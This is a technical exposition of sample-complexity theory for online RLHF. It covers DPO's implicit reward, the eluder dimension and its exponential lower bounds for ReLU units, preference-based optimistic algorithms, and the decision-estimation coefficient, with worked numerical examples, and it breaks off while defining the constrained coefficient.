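# Coverability, sequential extrapolation and generalized eluder coefficients in the theory of online RLHF

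## The setting and the step that every analysis must bound

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. In offline RLHF, developers collect all the judgements before training starts. In online RLHF, the model writes new responses during training, people or another model compare them, and the next update uses these judgements. Collecting judgements is slow and expensive, so theorists ask how many online RLHF needs to train a model that comes close to the best one available.

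Most of the proven bounds on the number of comparisons grow with two quantities. The first is the size of the model class, which governs how hard it is to fit the judgements. The second is a coefficient that limits how often a model that fits all past judgements can still be wrong about the responses it writes next. The main candidates for this coefficient are the eluder dimension, the decision-estimation coefficient, coverability, the sequential extrapolation coefficient and the generalized eluder coefficient.

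### The protocol and the preference model

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, set out the online protocol in its plainest form. Training runs for T rounds, and round t goes as follows:

1. A prompt x arrives from a fixed distribution.
2. The current policy π_t produces two responses, y and y′.
3. A labeller picks the better one.
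4. The algorithm adds the comparison to its data and computes the next policy from everything collected so far.

A policy is a language model treated as a distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. The policy class Π is the set of policies that training may return. In practice, it contains every possible setting of the weights of one network architecture. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. Some algorithms draw the second response of each pair from π_ref instead of the current policy π_t.

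One can treat a whole response as a single action or as a sequence of token choices. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) work token by token in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* and note that the two descriptions are equivalent for language models. The single-action view makes the formulas shorter.

The analyses need some link between the labeller's choices and the quality of responses. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which posits a hidden reward r(x,y) for each response and sets

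P(y beats y′ | x) = exp(r(x,y)) / (exp(r(x,y)) + exp(r(x,y′))) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Only the difference in reward matters. The reward range R_max is the largest that this difference can be.

The assumption excludes cyclic preferences, because no assignment of rewards reproduces the choices of people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) gives such cycles as a reason to model preferences directly. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, analyse both reward-based and direct preference models. Without a scalar reward there may be no single best response, so their target in the direct case is the equilibrium of a game between two policies.

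### The objective and its solution

Maximizing reward alone would let the policy drift anywhere. The usual objective therefore charges for distance from the reference policy:

J_β(π) = E[ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ],

with prompts from the fixed distribution and responses from π. The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between π and π_ref, and the weight β is the price per unit of it. (Wang and colleagues write η for 1/β.) Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the charge: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward estimate is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

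The objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and define

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log( π⋆(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this expression for r into the objective gives, for that prompt, β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π⋆. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π⋆ is the unique best policy and its value is β log Z(x).

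For a language model nobody can compute Z(x), which sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues saw that training on comparisons does not require it. The Bradley-Terry model depends on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference β log Z(x) cancels. The probability that y beats y′ is then a function of π⋆ and π_ref alone. Replace the unknown π⋆ by a trainable π, ask which π makes the observed choices most likely, and the result is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

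L(π) = − Σ log σ( β log( π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x) ) − β log( π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x) ) ),

where the sum runs over the comparisons, y₊ is the response that the labeller picked and y₋ the other one.

Every policy thus defines an implicit reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and minimizing the DPO loss fits that reward to the judgements. Working with policies instead of reward models loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ by a term that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, each such family of equivalent rewards has a member of the implicit form. The policy class Π therefore also serves as a class of reward models, and an error in a policy is also an error in its implicit reward.

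### One prompt and three responses

Suppose there is a single prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. Let β = 1 and the reference policy be uniform. The labeller prefers B to A with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and C to B with the same probability. The labeller prefers C to A with probability σ(2) = 0.881, so the worst response still beats the best about one time in eight.

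| Response | Reward r | exp(r) | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Implicit reward of π⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.090 | −1.309 |
| B | 1 | 2.718 | 0.333 | 0.245 | −0.309 |
| C | 2 | 7.389 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.691 |

Each optimal probability is exp(r) divided by the sum of the exp(r) values, 11.107. The implicit rewards are the true rewards minus log Z = log(11.107/3) = 1.309, so the gaps between them are still exactly 1.

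The value of the optimal policy is also 1.309, which is an average reward of 1.575 minus a KL penalty of 0.266. The reference policy has no KL penalty and a value of 1. A policy that always answers C earns the full reward of 2, but its penalty is log 3 = 1.099, so its value is only 0.901, lower than the reference policy's. This ranking depends on β, the weight on the KL penalty. At β = 0.1 the optimal policy would answer C more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Most of the theory focuses on small β because the trained model can then move far from the reference policy.

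### Regret, realizability and the size of the class

Regret is the total shortfall in value over all rounds, Σ_t [ J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π_t) ]. In the example, running the reference policy adds 0.309 to the regret each round. Sample complexity is the number of comparisons an algorithm needs to return a policy within ε of the best. A bound on regret gives a bound on sample complexity, because the best of T policies is at least as good as their average, so at least one is within ε of the best once regret divided by T falls below ε. Chen and colleagues define regret using raw reward alone, without the KL penalty. Xie and colleagues include the penalty and point out that for small enough β, a guarantee for J_β also gives one for raw reward.

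These guarantees also require that the class contain the right answer, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) calls realizability. A class of reward models must contain the true reward, and a policy class Π must contain π⋆. The implicit reward makes these two conditions equivalent. Xie and colleagues regard realizability as a minimal assumption. Nobody can check it directly for a given network, because π⋆ is the unknown policy that training is meant to find.

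Given realizability, the logarithm of the number of policies in the class, log|Π|, measures how hard the class is to fit. The reason is a counting argument. A wrong model can match the data by luck, but the chance of this shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. With |Π| candidates, the chance that at least one wrong model gets lucky is at most |Π| times larger, and log|Π| extra comparisons, up to a constant, make up for that factor. Foster and Rakhlin state the result for regression with squared error: after T examples, the model that fits best has an expected error of order log|Π|/T. The number of possible inputs does not appear in the bound and may be infinite. (For infinite classes, covering numbers take the place of the count.)

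The bound holds for new inputs from the same distribution as the old ones. Online RLHF breaks this condition because each update changes the distribution of responses. Foster and Rakhlin point out that fitting the data as well as possible is close to optimal in supervised learning but not in decision making, because a decision-maker learns nothing about options it never tries.

A class of reward models can be easy to fit but hard to explore. Suppose one prompt has a million possible responses, exactly one has reward 1, and the rest have reward 0. The class contains one model for each possible location of the good response. The logarithm of its size, which measures how hard it is to fit, is only about 14. Yet when two responses with reward 0 are compared, the result is a coin toss that reveals nothing about the other 999,998. Even with a perfect labeller who declared a tie whenever both responses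 had reward 0, the search would take 250,000 comparisons on average. A real language model starts with better guesses than a uniform one, but this helps only if the good response is among them. Xie and colleagues prove that passive exploration, sampling from the current policy with no term that favours untried responses, can fail for this reason.

### From old responses to new ones

The standard remedy is optimism, which means acting on the model that predicts the highest achievable value among those that fit the data. The resulting policy either earns a high reward or produces the responses that the model overrates, in which case the labeller's choices reveal the mistake.

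To see what this buys, write r̂ for the chosen reward model, π̂ for its optimal policy and V̂ for the value that r̂ predicts for π̂. Comparisons cannot determine a constant added to all rewards for a prompt, so shift both r̂ and the true r to average zero under π_ref. Running π̂ in the real world yields V̂ minus whatever the model got wrong about the responses that π̂ writes. With V⋆ for the true optimal value, the regret of the round is therefore

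V⋆ − J_β(π̂) = E[ r̂(x,y) − r(x,y) ] − (V̂ − V⋆), with y from π̂.

The expectation is the model's prediction error on its own new responses, and V̂ − V⋆ is its overestimate of the best achievable value. Xie and colleagues prove the same identity in terms of log-probabilities, with any comparison policy in place of π_ref. Under realizability, the true model is, with high probability, among those that fit the data, so the optimistic choice predicts at least V⋆ and V̂ − V⋆ is nonnegative. Regret is then at most the prediction error, which doesn't depend on the unknown optimal policy.

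The analysis must still bound that error, but the data give a bound on a different one. Xie and colleagues show that, with high probability, for any policy that fits the past comparisons at least as well as π⋆, the squared distances between its preference probabilities and the true ones, summed over all earlier rounds, are at most a constant times log|Π|. A conversion factor that depends on the reward range turns this into a bound on squared errors in reward. But the sum runs over pairs from the sampling policies of earlier rounds, while the regret depends on responses from π̂. The mismatch is systematic, because a policy built to maximize r̂ favours the responses on which r̂ is too high.

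In the three-response example, suppose the comparisons so far involve only A and B, and the class contains both the true rewards 0, 1 and 2 and a rival with rewards 0, 1 and 3. The rival's error on the old data is zero, however many comparisons there are. Optimism selects the rival because it predicts the higher value (0.738 against 0.309, after the shift). The rival's policy answers C 84 per cent of the time. The prediction error on these new responses is 0.510 and the overestimate is 0.429, which leaves a regret of 0.08 for the round. Optimism does little harm here, and it generates the missing evidence. The rival predicts that C beats B with probability 0.881, while the true probability is 0.731, so about 36 comparisons of C with B make the true model, on average, about twenty times more likely than the rival.

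A larger class may hold many such rivals, each right about everything tried so far and wrong about something new. Every coefficient in this field is meant to bound the transfer of accuracy from old responses to new ones. Let S be the sum, over T rounds, of the accumulated squared errors on old responses, and suppose a number d guarantees that the prediction errors on new responses, summed over the same rounds, never exceed √(d · S). Each round adds at most about log|Π| to S, so regret is at most of order √(d · T · log|Π|), and about d · log|Π| / ε² comparisons suffice for a policy within ε of the best, leaving aside factors that depend on the reward range. For the million-response haystack, log|Π| is only 14, so d has to reflect how many comparisons the search needs.

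## 2013 to 2022: the eluder dimension

The eluder dimension is the oldest candidate for the number d. Russo and Van Roy defined it in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (2013) for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and observes a noisy reward. The name comes from their picture of a politician trying to elude reporters. She must tell them something new each time, and the dimension measures how long she can continue before they work out her position. In RLHF, an action corresponds to a response, or to a pair of responses when the feedback is a comparison. The definition covers both, so this section calls them inputs.

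### The definition

Let F be a class of functions, each of which predicts a reward f(x) for every input x, and fix a scale ε > 0. An input x is ε-dependent on earlier inputs x₁, …, x_n if every pair of functions f and f̃ in F with

√( Σ_i (f(x_i) − f̃(x_i))² ) ≤ ε

also satisfies f(x) − f̃(x) ≤ ε. Near agreement on the old inputs then forces near agreement on the new one. Otherwise x is ε-independent of the earlier inputs: some pair of functions nearly agrees on all of them and still differs by more than ε at x.

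The ε-eluder dimension, dim_E(F, ε), is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, each input is ε′-independent of the ones before it. For linear functions and exact agreement, this equals the dimension of the vector space. In the three-response example, the class of two reward models has eluder dimension 1 at any scale below 1, because the models differ only on response C.

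Later papers often fix one function in each pair to be the true one. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) uses this variant, which is never larger than the original. The variant is also at most the number of inputs, and at most one less than the number of functions.

### From the definition to a regret bound

An optimistic algorithm needs a set of functions that fit the data so far. Russo and Van Roy take the function with the smallest squared error on past rewards and keep every function whose squared distance from it, summed over the past inputs, is at most β. For a finite class F, setting β to order log|F| keeps the true function in the set with high probability. The width of the set at an input is the largest difference between two members' predictions there. Under optimism, the regret of a round is at most the prediction error on the chosen input, which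 is at most the width there. Total regret is therefore at most the sum of the widths at the chosen inputs.

We can bound that sum by counting the rounds in which the width exceeds ε. In such a round, two functions in the set differ by more than ε at the new input. Both lie within √β of the best fit on the past inputs, so their squared differences there add up to at most 4β. If the new input is ε-dependent on some group of past inputs, the squared differences on that group add up to more than ε², because otherwise the two functions would differ by at most ε at the new input. The new input is therefore ε-dependent on fewer than 4β/ε² disjoint groups.

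Now build the groups as learning proceeds. Whenever the width exceeds ε, put the new input into the first group of which it is ε-independent, and start a new group if there is none. Within each group every input is ε-independent of its predecessors, so no group holds more than dim_E(F, ε) inputs. A new group starts only when the input is ε-dependent on every existing group, so the number of groups stays below 4β/ε² + 1. It follows that the width exceeds ε in at most

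(4β/ε² + 1) · dim_E(F, ε)

rounds. Apart from the first dim_E(F, ε) or so, the k-th largest width is then at most of order √(β · dim_E / k). Since the sum of 1/√k over T rounds is about 2√T, the widths add up to order √(dim_E · β · T). With β of order log|F|, this is the bound √(d · T · log|F|) of the previous section, and d is the eluder dimension.

Russo and Van Roy also state the result for infinite classes, replacing |F| with a covering number and taking both the covering number and the eluder dimension at scale 1/T². They prove the same rate for Thompson sampling, which draws a function from the posterior distribution and acts as if it were true. That guarantee holds on average over the prior distribution of the true function.

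### Linear functions

Suppose every function in the class has the form f(x) = ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩, where φ(x) is a known vector of d features with length at most 1 and θ is an unknown vector with length at most R. The eluder dimension is then about d, up to a logarithm. The proof is known as the elliptical potential argument. Take an ε-independent sequence and write φ_k for the features of its k-th input. Independence means that two parameter vectors have a difference v with Σ_{i<k} ⟨v, φ_i⟩² ≤ ε² and ⟨v, φ_k⟩ > ε. Collect the earlier inputs in the matrix

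V_k = λI + Σ_{i<k} φ_i φ_iᵀ, with λ = ε²/(4R²).

1. The length of v is at most 2R, so vᵀV_k v ≤ ε² + 4R²λ = 2ε².
2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, ⟨v, φ_k⟩² is at most vᵀV_k v times φ_kᵀV_k⁻¹φ_k. Since the left side exceeds ε², φ_kᵀV_k⁻¹φ_k exceeds 1/2.
3. Adding φ_kφ_kᵀ to V_k multiplies its determinant by 1 + φ_kᵀV_k⁻¹φ_k, which is more than 3/2. After n inputs the determinant has grown by a factor of more than (3/2)ⁿ.
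4. Each input adds at most 1 to the trace of the matrix, and the trace limits the determinant. The growth after n inputs is therefore at most (1 + 4R²n/(dε²))^d.

The lower bound on the growth is exponential in n and the upper bound is polynomial, so n cannot exceed a constant times d · log(R/ε). Geometrically, the differences v that are still possible lie in an ellipsoid, and each ε-independent input removes a fixed share of its volume. With R = 2, the inequality allows about 26 inputs per dimension when ε = 0.1 and about 39 when ε = 0.01.

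*A Free Lunch from the Noise* (2021) gives a fully explicit version of the upper bound, which is about 4.75 · d · log(3 + 12R²/ε²) + 1 for features of length at most 1. Li and colleagues also give a matching lower bound of order d · log(R/ε), so the order of growth cannot be improved.

### One function per input

The opposite case is a class of N functions on N inputs, in which the i-th function equals 1 at input i and 0 everywhere else, together with the function that is 0 everywhere. Take the inputs in any order. At input i, the i-th function and the zero function differ by 1, although they agree on all other inputs. Every input is thus independent of its predecessors at any scale below 1, and the eluder dimension is N. The logarithm of the class size is only log(N + 1). Apart from the zero function, this is the haystack class of the previous section, and the eluder dimension captures the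 cost of the search, which the class size misses. (Russo and Van Roy leave out the zero function and still give the dimension as N. Under their definition it is N − 1, since the last input follows from the others.)

They use this class to show why the usual measures from supervised learning are not enough. The class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which governs how many random examples a learner needs to predict labels, is 1. A learner who always predicts 0 is wrong on only one input in N, but that is the input the learner needs to find.

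A problem can be easy even when its eluder dimension is large. Threshold functions on the inputs 1 to n are 0 below some cut-off and 1 from there on. Li and colleagues note that the class of these functions has eluder dimension n if it also includes the zero function. But input n is optimal for every function in the class, so a learner who always picks it has zero regret. An optimistic learner considers a reward of 1 possible at every input that the data have not ruled out, so with unlucky tie-breaking it may try the inputs in order, starting from 1.

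The eluder dimension of a class can also be far smaller than the number of features needed to describe the class linearly. Li and colleagues prove this for the parity functions, each of which multiplies together a chosen subset of d inputs that are 1 or −1. The eluder dimension of this class is at most d, but writing its functions as an increasing function of a linear one takes at least 2^(d/2) − 1 features, which is more than a million for d = 40. Results based on the eluder dimension therefore apply beyond linear and generalized linear models.

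### Neural networks

They do not reach far into neural networks. In 2021 two groups independently proved that the eluder dimension is exponential for a class with barely any nonlinearity. Li and colleagues study a single rectified linear unit (ReLU) with a bias,

f(x) = max(⟨θ, x⟩ + b, 0),

where x is any point in the unit ball of d dimensions and θ and b together have length at most R. Their lower bound on the eluder dimension is (R/4ε)^(d/2) for every ε below R/4.

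The proof embeds the single-point class in the network. It uses many unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most 1 − ε. For each vector u, setting θ = u and b = −(1 − ε) makes the unit output ε at u and 0 at all the others. The number of such vectors can grow exponentially with d. For d = 100, R = 2 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound on the eluder dimension is 5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10³⁴. The linear class with the same d, R and ε has an eluder dimension of at most about 2,600, although a ReLU unit has only one more parameter than a linear function.

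Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, state a lower bound of order ε^(−(d−1)) on the eluder dimension of the same kind of unit. They also prove that any algorithm needs at least order ε^(−(d−2)) samples in the worst case to find a near-optimal input for this class, even when the rewards are noiseless. In their hard instances, the reward is positive on a tiny cap of the sphere and zero elsewhere.

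But for some related problems, the eluder dimension overstates the difficulty or optimism itself is inefficient. Foster and Rakhlin call the eluder dimension overly pessimistic for a single ReLU neuron, because a different algorithm does better. Consider the neuron without a bias, max(⟨θ, x⟩, 0). Its eluder dimension is still exponential, because one coordinate of the input can act as the bias. But half of all directions now produce a positive reward, and if the learner tries random unit vectors, the average of reward times input points along θ. The learner can therefore find the best input with a number of samples polynomial in d. Dong and colleagues give a starker example, in which the true reward is linear but the learner's class consists of two-layer networks of width d. An optimistic learner with the tightest possible confidence bounds still needs exponentially many samples, because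 it keeps testing for nonlinear bumps that don't exist.

The lower bounds on the eluder dimension apply to single ReLU units with a bias. Dong and colleagues extend theirs to two-layer leaky ReLU networks, because these can reproduce an ordinary ReLU unit. The bounds do not apply to a single unit whose activation is strictly increasing with a slope bounded away from zero, because a class of such units behaves much like a linear class. For deeper networks with other activations, Dong and colleagues only conjecture that the impossibility holds.

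The eluder dimension never falls when a class grows, so any larger network that can reproduce these ReLU units on the same inputs also has an exponential eluder dimension. A language model's inputs are finite strings of tokens rather than all the points in a ball. This difference alone does little to limit the eluder dimension, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already gives 10¹⁵ three-token responses. Extending the theorem to a language model would require showing that its internal representations of responses contain exponentially many directions that a single unit could pick out. This is plausible for a large network with all its weights free, but neither paper proves it.

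Even if this is true, online RLHF need not fail. The eluder dimension describes the worst sequence of inputs for the worst functions in the class, whereas training starts from a pretrained model and a real reward is unlikely to be a single spike. But the bound √(d · T · log|F|) would no longer guarantee anything useful. With d near 10³⁴, it is larger than T for any T that anyone could run, and regret cannot exceed T anyway when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

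### First uses with preferences

The eluder dimension spread from bandits to multi-step reinforcement learning before anyone applied it to preferences. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, Osband and Van Roy (2014) proved a regret bound of order √(d_K · d_E · T), where d_E is the eluder dimension and d_K, the Kolmogorov dimension, plays the role of the log class size. *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* gave a regret bound for learners that fit only a value function, without a model of the environment. A variant called the Bellman eluder dimension followed in 2021. Some logarithmic regret bounds for KL-regularized training still rely on an eluder dimension.

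Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, applied the eluder dimension to preference-based reinforcement learning with general function classes. Earlier guarantees for learning from preferences assumed small, finite sets of states and actions. In each of K episodes of H steps, their learner runs two policies and observes only which of the two trajectories a person prefers. It learns the preference probability directly, without assuming a hidden reward, and the benchmark is a policy that beats or ties every other. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, later pointed out that such a policy always exists if it may choose at random.

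The algorithm of Chen, Zhong and colleagues is called Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP). In each episode it takes the following steps:

1. Fit the preference function and the transition probabilities to all past data by least squares.
2. Form a confidence set around each fit, and use its width as a bonus that measures uncertainty.
3. Keep every policy that no other policy clearly beats, which means that its estimated chance of winning plus the bonuses is at least 1/2 against every opponent.
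4. From the policies that remain, run the pair with the largest expected bonus, and ask for a preference.

The third step limits regret, because a policy survives only if its shortfall could still be due to uncertainty. The fourth step reduces that uncertainty as fast as possible. Their Theorem 4.1 bounds the regret, up to logarithms, by

√( d_P · H · K · log N_P ) + √( d_T · K · log N_T ).

Here d_P and d_T are the eluder dimensions of the transition class and the preference class at scale 1/K, and N_P and N_T are their covering numbers. For language models, the transitions are known because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. This leaves only the second term, which has the same form as the bandit bound.

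If both classes are linear, with d̃_P and d̃_T features, their eluder dimensions and log covering numbers grow in proportion to the number of features, and the regret bound is of order d̃_P√(HK) + d̃_T√K. There is a lower bound of order d̃_P√K + d̃_T√K, so apart from logarithms, only the factor √H in the first term could be improved.

For linear rewards under the Bradley-Terry model, Chen, Zhong and colleagues bound the eluder dimension by about d · r², where r is the ratio of the sigmoid's largest slope to its smallest over the reward range. A larger range R_max includes flatter parts of the sigmoid, so r² grows from about 1,400 at R_max = 5 to about 30 million at R_max = 10.

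### Turning preferences into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin asked whether learning from preferences needs its own theory. Their Preference-to-Reward interface lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm run on preference data by supplying it with numerical rewards. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers collected so far, and one fixed trajectory τ₀ for comparison. When the algorithm requests a reward for a new trajectory τ, the interface checks how much the functions in the set disagree about r(τ) − r(τ₀). If the disagreement is below 2ε₀, it returns the difference given by any one of them. Otherwise it has people compare τ with τ₀ m times, converts the share of wins into a reward difference by inverting the sigmoid, and removes the functions that no longer fit.

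The eluder dimension bounds the number of trajectories that people have to judge. Wang, Liu and Jin set the tolerance of the set so that any two functions in it are within ε₀ of each other on all trajectories judged so far. A new trajectory goes to people only if two of these functions differ by at least 2ε₀ on it, which makes it ε₀-independent of the earlier ones. This can happen at most d̄ times, where d̄ is the eluder dimension at scale ε₀ of the reward class with an arbitrary constant added to each function. (The constant is there because comparisons reveal only differences. For linear rewards it barely changes the dimension, but for general classes the best bound they give is larger by a factor that grows as ε₀ shrinks.)

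The squared errors of the d̄ labels must together stay within the tolerance, so m must also grow with d̄. The total is about d̄²/(α²ε₀²) comparisons, where α is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the reward range. The algorithm generates as many trajectories as it would with true rewards, and the number of human judgements does not grow with the number of trajectories. The underlying algorithm must tolerate reward errors of 2ε₀, as many standard ones do.

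The drawback is the factor 1/α², which under the Bradley-Terry model is about 26 for a reward range of 1, about 22,600 for a range of 5 and about 485 million for a range of 10. It grows this quickly because a large change in reward hardly changes the share of wins near the flat end of the sigmoid.

Wang, Liu and Jin also adapt an existing optimistic algorithm directly. Each round, it takes all reward models whose likelihood on the comparisons is close to the maximum, picks the policy and model that together give the highest predicted value relative to τ₀, and compares one new trajectory with τ₀. With known transitions and responses treated as single actions, it needs about d̄ · log|R| / (α²ε²) comparisons to find a policy within ε of the best, where R is the class of reward models. This is the previous section's d · log|Π| / ε² with the slope factor included.

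### Why neither method could run on a language model

Both methods depend on the width of a confidence set, which nobody knows how to compute for a large network. For a linear class, the width follows from the quantity φᵀV⁻¹φ in the elliptical potential argument, which is quick to compute. For a network, finding the width means searching for two settings of billions of weights that both fit every past comparison but disagree as much as possible about a new response. The reward interface must solve this problem for each new response, and the optimistic variant must search over policies and reward models at the same time. PbOP also has to check each candidate policy against every other policy, and Chen, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it is computationally inefficient. According to Wang, Liu and Jin, it is inefficient even with a small, finite number of states.

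Russo and Van Roy had already warned that the optimistic choice can be exceptionally difficult to compute, and recommended Thompson sampling to avoid this. But exact Thompson sampling would require drawing a whole network from its probability distribution given the data, which is no easier for a network of this size.

The reward interface has a further problem with neural classes, because it uses the eluder dimension as a setting as well as in its analysis. The number m of repeated comparisons per trajectory is proportional to d̄. For the single ReLU unit with 100 inputs, people would have to compare the first uncertain trajectory with τ₀ more than 10³⁴ times before training could continue.

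## 2021 to 2023: the decision-estimation coefficient

A large eluder dimension does not prove that a problem is hard. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) introduced the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), which gives a lower bound on the regret of every algorithm and an upper bound on the regret of a specific one.

### A game between the learner and the worst model

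Suppose a learner repeatedly makes a decision a and observes an outcome. In RLHF, the decision is which pair of responses to compare, and the outcome is the labeller's choice. A model M specifies the probability distribution M(a) of the outcome of each decision, and its mean reward f_M(a). Write a_M for the decision with the highest mean reward under M. The learner knows a class 𝓜 of models that contains the true one, and it has a current guess M̄, the reference model. (This is unrelated to the reference policy π_ref.) The DEC at scale γ > 0 is

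dec_γ(𝓜, M̄) = min_p max_{M ∈ 𝓜} E_{a∼p}[ f_M(a_M) − f_M(a) − γ · D²(M(a), M̄(a)) ].

The learner chooses a distribution p over decisions, and an opponent who knows p answers with the worst model in the class. The difference f_M(a_M) − f_M(a) is the regret of decision a if M is true. The last term is the squared Hellinger distance,

D²(P, Q) = Σ_o ( √P(o) − √Q(o) )²,

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no outcome in common. It measures how well one observation separates M from the guess. In the three-response example, the distance between the true model and its rival is 0.037 when the labeller compares C with B, and 0 when the labeller compares A with B.

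A small DEC means the learner can choose p so that, whichever model is true, either regret is small or the observations soon show that the guess is wrong. The parameter γ sets how much regret the learner accepts in exchange for information.

The squared difference in mean reward is a simpler measure of information, but it can understate how much an observation reveals. Foster, Kakade and colleagues describe a bandit problem in which the low-order digits of the best arm's reward encode its index. Pulling that arm once identifies it as the best, even if its mean reward is barely higher than the others'.

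### The Estimation-to-Decisions algorithm

The algorithm that goes with the coefficient is Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D). Each round has three steps:

1. Estimate the true model from all observations so far. Call the estimate M̂_t.
2. Solve the game with M̂_t as the reference model. The solution is a distribution p_t over decisions.
3. Draw a decision from p_t and add the outcome to the data.

For a finite class, the first step can use Vovk's aggregating algorithm, which averages all models in the class, weighting each by the likelihood it assigns to the past data. The average might not be in the class.

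The regret bound follows almost directly from the definition. The true model M⋆ is among those the opponent can choose, so the regret of round t exceeds γ times the expected squared distance between M⋆ and M̂_t by at most the DEC. Adding up the rounds gives

regret ≤ T · dec_γ + γ · Est,

where dec_γ is the largest DEC over all possible estimates and Est is the sum of those squared distances. With the aggregating algorithm, Est is at most log|𝓜| on average.

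In the analysis of optimism, the hard step is showing that estimates accurate on old responses are also accurate on new ones. Here, Est already counts errors on new decisions, because the learner computes each estimate before making the decision, and the bound log|𝓜| on Est holds for any sequence of decisions. The remaining difficulty, which the DEC has to account for, is turning good predictions into good decisions.

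In the million-response haystack, for example, predicting a reward near 0 everywhere is almost always right, but each round of the search still incurs a regret of 1. Take the model with reward 0 everywhere as the reference. Under any distribution p the learner chooses, some response has probability at most one in a million, and the opponent can place the reward there. The value of the game is then at least 1 − (1 + 2γ)/10⁶, so γ must reach about 500,000 before the DEC can be zero.

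### The K-armed bandit

Suppose there are K arms with rewards between 0 and 1, and pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others. Foster, Kakade and colleagues show that the DEC is then of order K/γ.

For the lower bound, let every arm pay 1 with probability 1/2 under the reference model, and let the opponent raise one arm's probability to 1/2 + Δ. The squared Hellinger distance is about Δ² for that arm and 0 for the rest. Under any p, some arm has a probability of at most 1/K. If the opponent raises that arm, the value of the game is at least about

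Δ(1 − 1/K) − γΔ²/K.

The opponent's best choice is Δ = (K − 1)/(2γ), and the value is then close to K/(4γ) when K is large.

The proof of the upper bound reverses the order of play. The opponent first commits to a probability distribution over models, and the learner responds knowing that distribution. Under mild conditions, this doesn't change the value of the game. The learner can then use Thompson sampling, playing each arm with the probability that it is the best arm under that distribution, which keeps the value at or below K/(4γ).

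Now take K = 10, T = 10,000 rounds and a class of 1,000 models, so that the estimation error is at most log 1,000 = 6.9. Ignoring constants, the regret bound is

100,000/γ + 6.9γ.

The two terms are equal at γ = 120, where each is about 830, so regret is at most about 1,660 out of a possible 10,000. In general, the bound is 2√(K · T · log|𝓜|), which has the same form as the bound for optimism, with K in place of the eluder dimension.

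The DEC depends on how much one decision reveals about the others. If each pull also showed the rewards of all other arms, the DEC would drop to order 1/γ for any number of arms, and the same calculation would give about 525.

Foster, Kakade and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that replaces log|𝓜| with the logarithm of the number of possibly optimal decisions. For ten arms, this lowers the logarithmic term from 6.9 to 2.3 and the bound to about 960. They prove that a suitable algorithm exists but do not construct it.

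### Lower bounds for every algorithm

The 2021 paper also proves that for any algorithm, some model in the class causes a regret of at least order

max_γ min{ T · dec_γ, γ }.

To see why, suppose the reference model M̄ is true and run the algorithm. The average of its distributions over decisions across all rounds is one possible choice of p, so by the definition of the DEC, the class contains a model M under which these decisions have a regret of at least dec_γ plus γ times the information they yield about M. If they yield little information, the algorithm cannot tell M from M̄, so it would make much the same decisions if M were true and would incur that regret. If they yield more information, their regret under M is also higher.

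For the ten arms, this lower bound is of order √(KT) ≈ 316. The upper bound of 1,660 is about five times as large, with a factor of √6.9 ≈ 2.6 coming from the estimation error and a factor of 2 from adding two equal terms. These calculations leave out constants. The constant in the high-probability version of the lower bound is below 1/190,000, so the theorem gives useful information about growth rates but not about actual numbers of comparisons.

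The 2021 lower bound had other weaknesses. It applied only to models close to the reference model, it needed an even narrower neighbourhood to cover average regret, and the reference model had to belong to the class. The haystack example shows how much the last restriction can matter. Suppose the class contains only the million models with one good response each, and the reference model is one of them. The learner can confirm or refute this model by trying its good response once. The DEC is then 0 for every γ above 1/2, although the search takes about 500,000 tries on average. If the reference model is instead the average of all million models, no single try is guaranteed to confirm or refute it, and the DEC reaches 0 only when γ is in the hundreds of thousands.

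Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, removed all three restrictions. Their constrained DEC replaces the penalty for information with a limit:

dec^c_ε(𝓜, M̄) = min_p max_M E_{a∼p}[ f_M(a_M) − f_M(a) ], over models M with E_{a∼p}[ D²(M(a), M̄(a)) ] ≤ ε².

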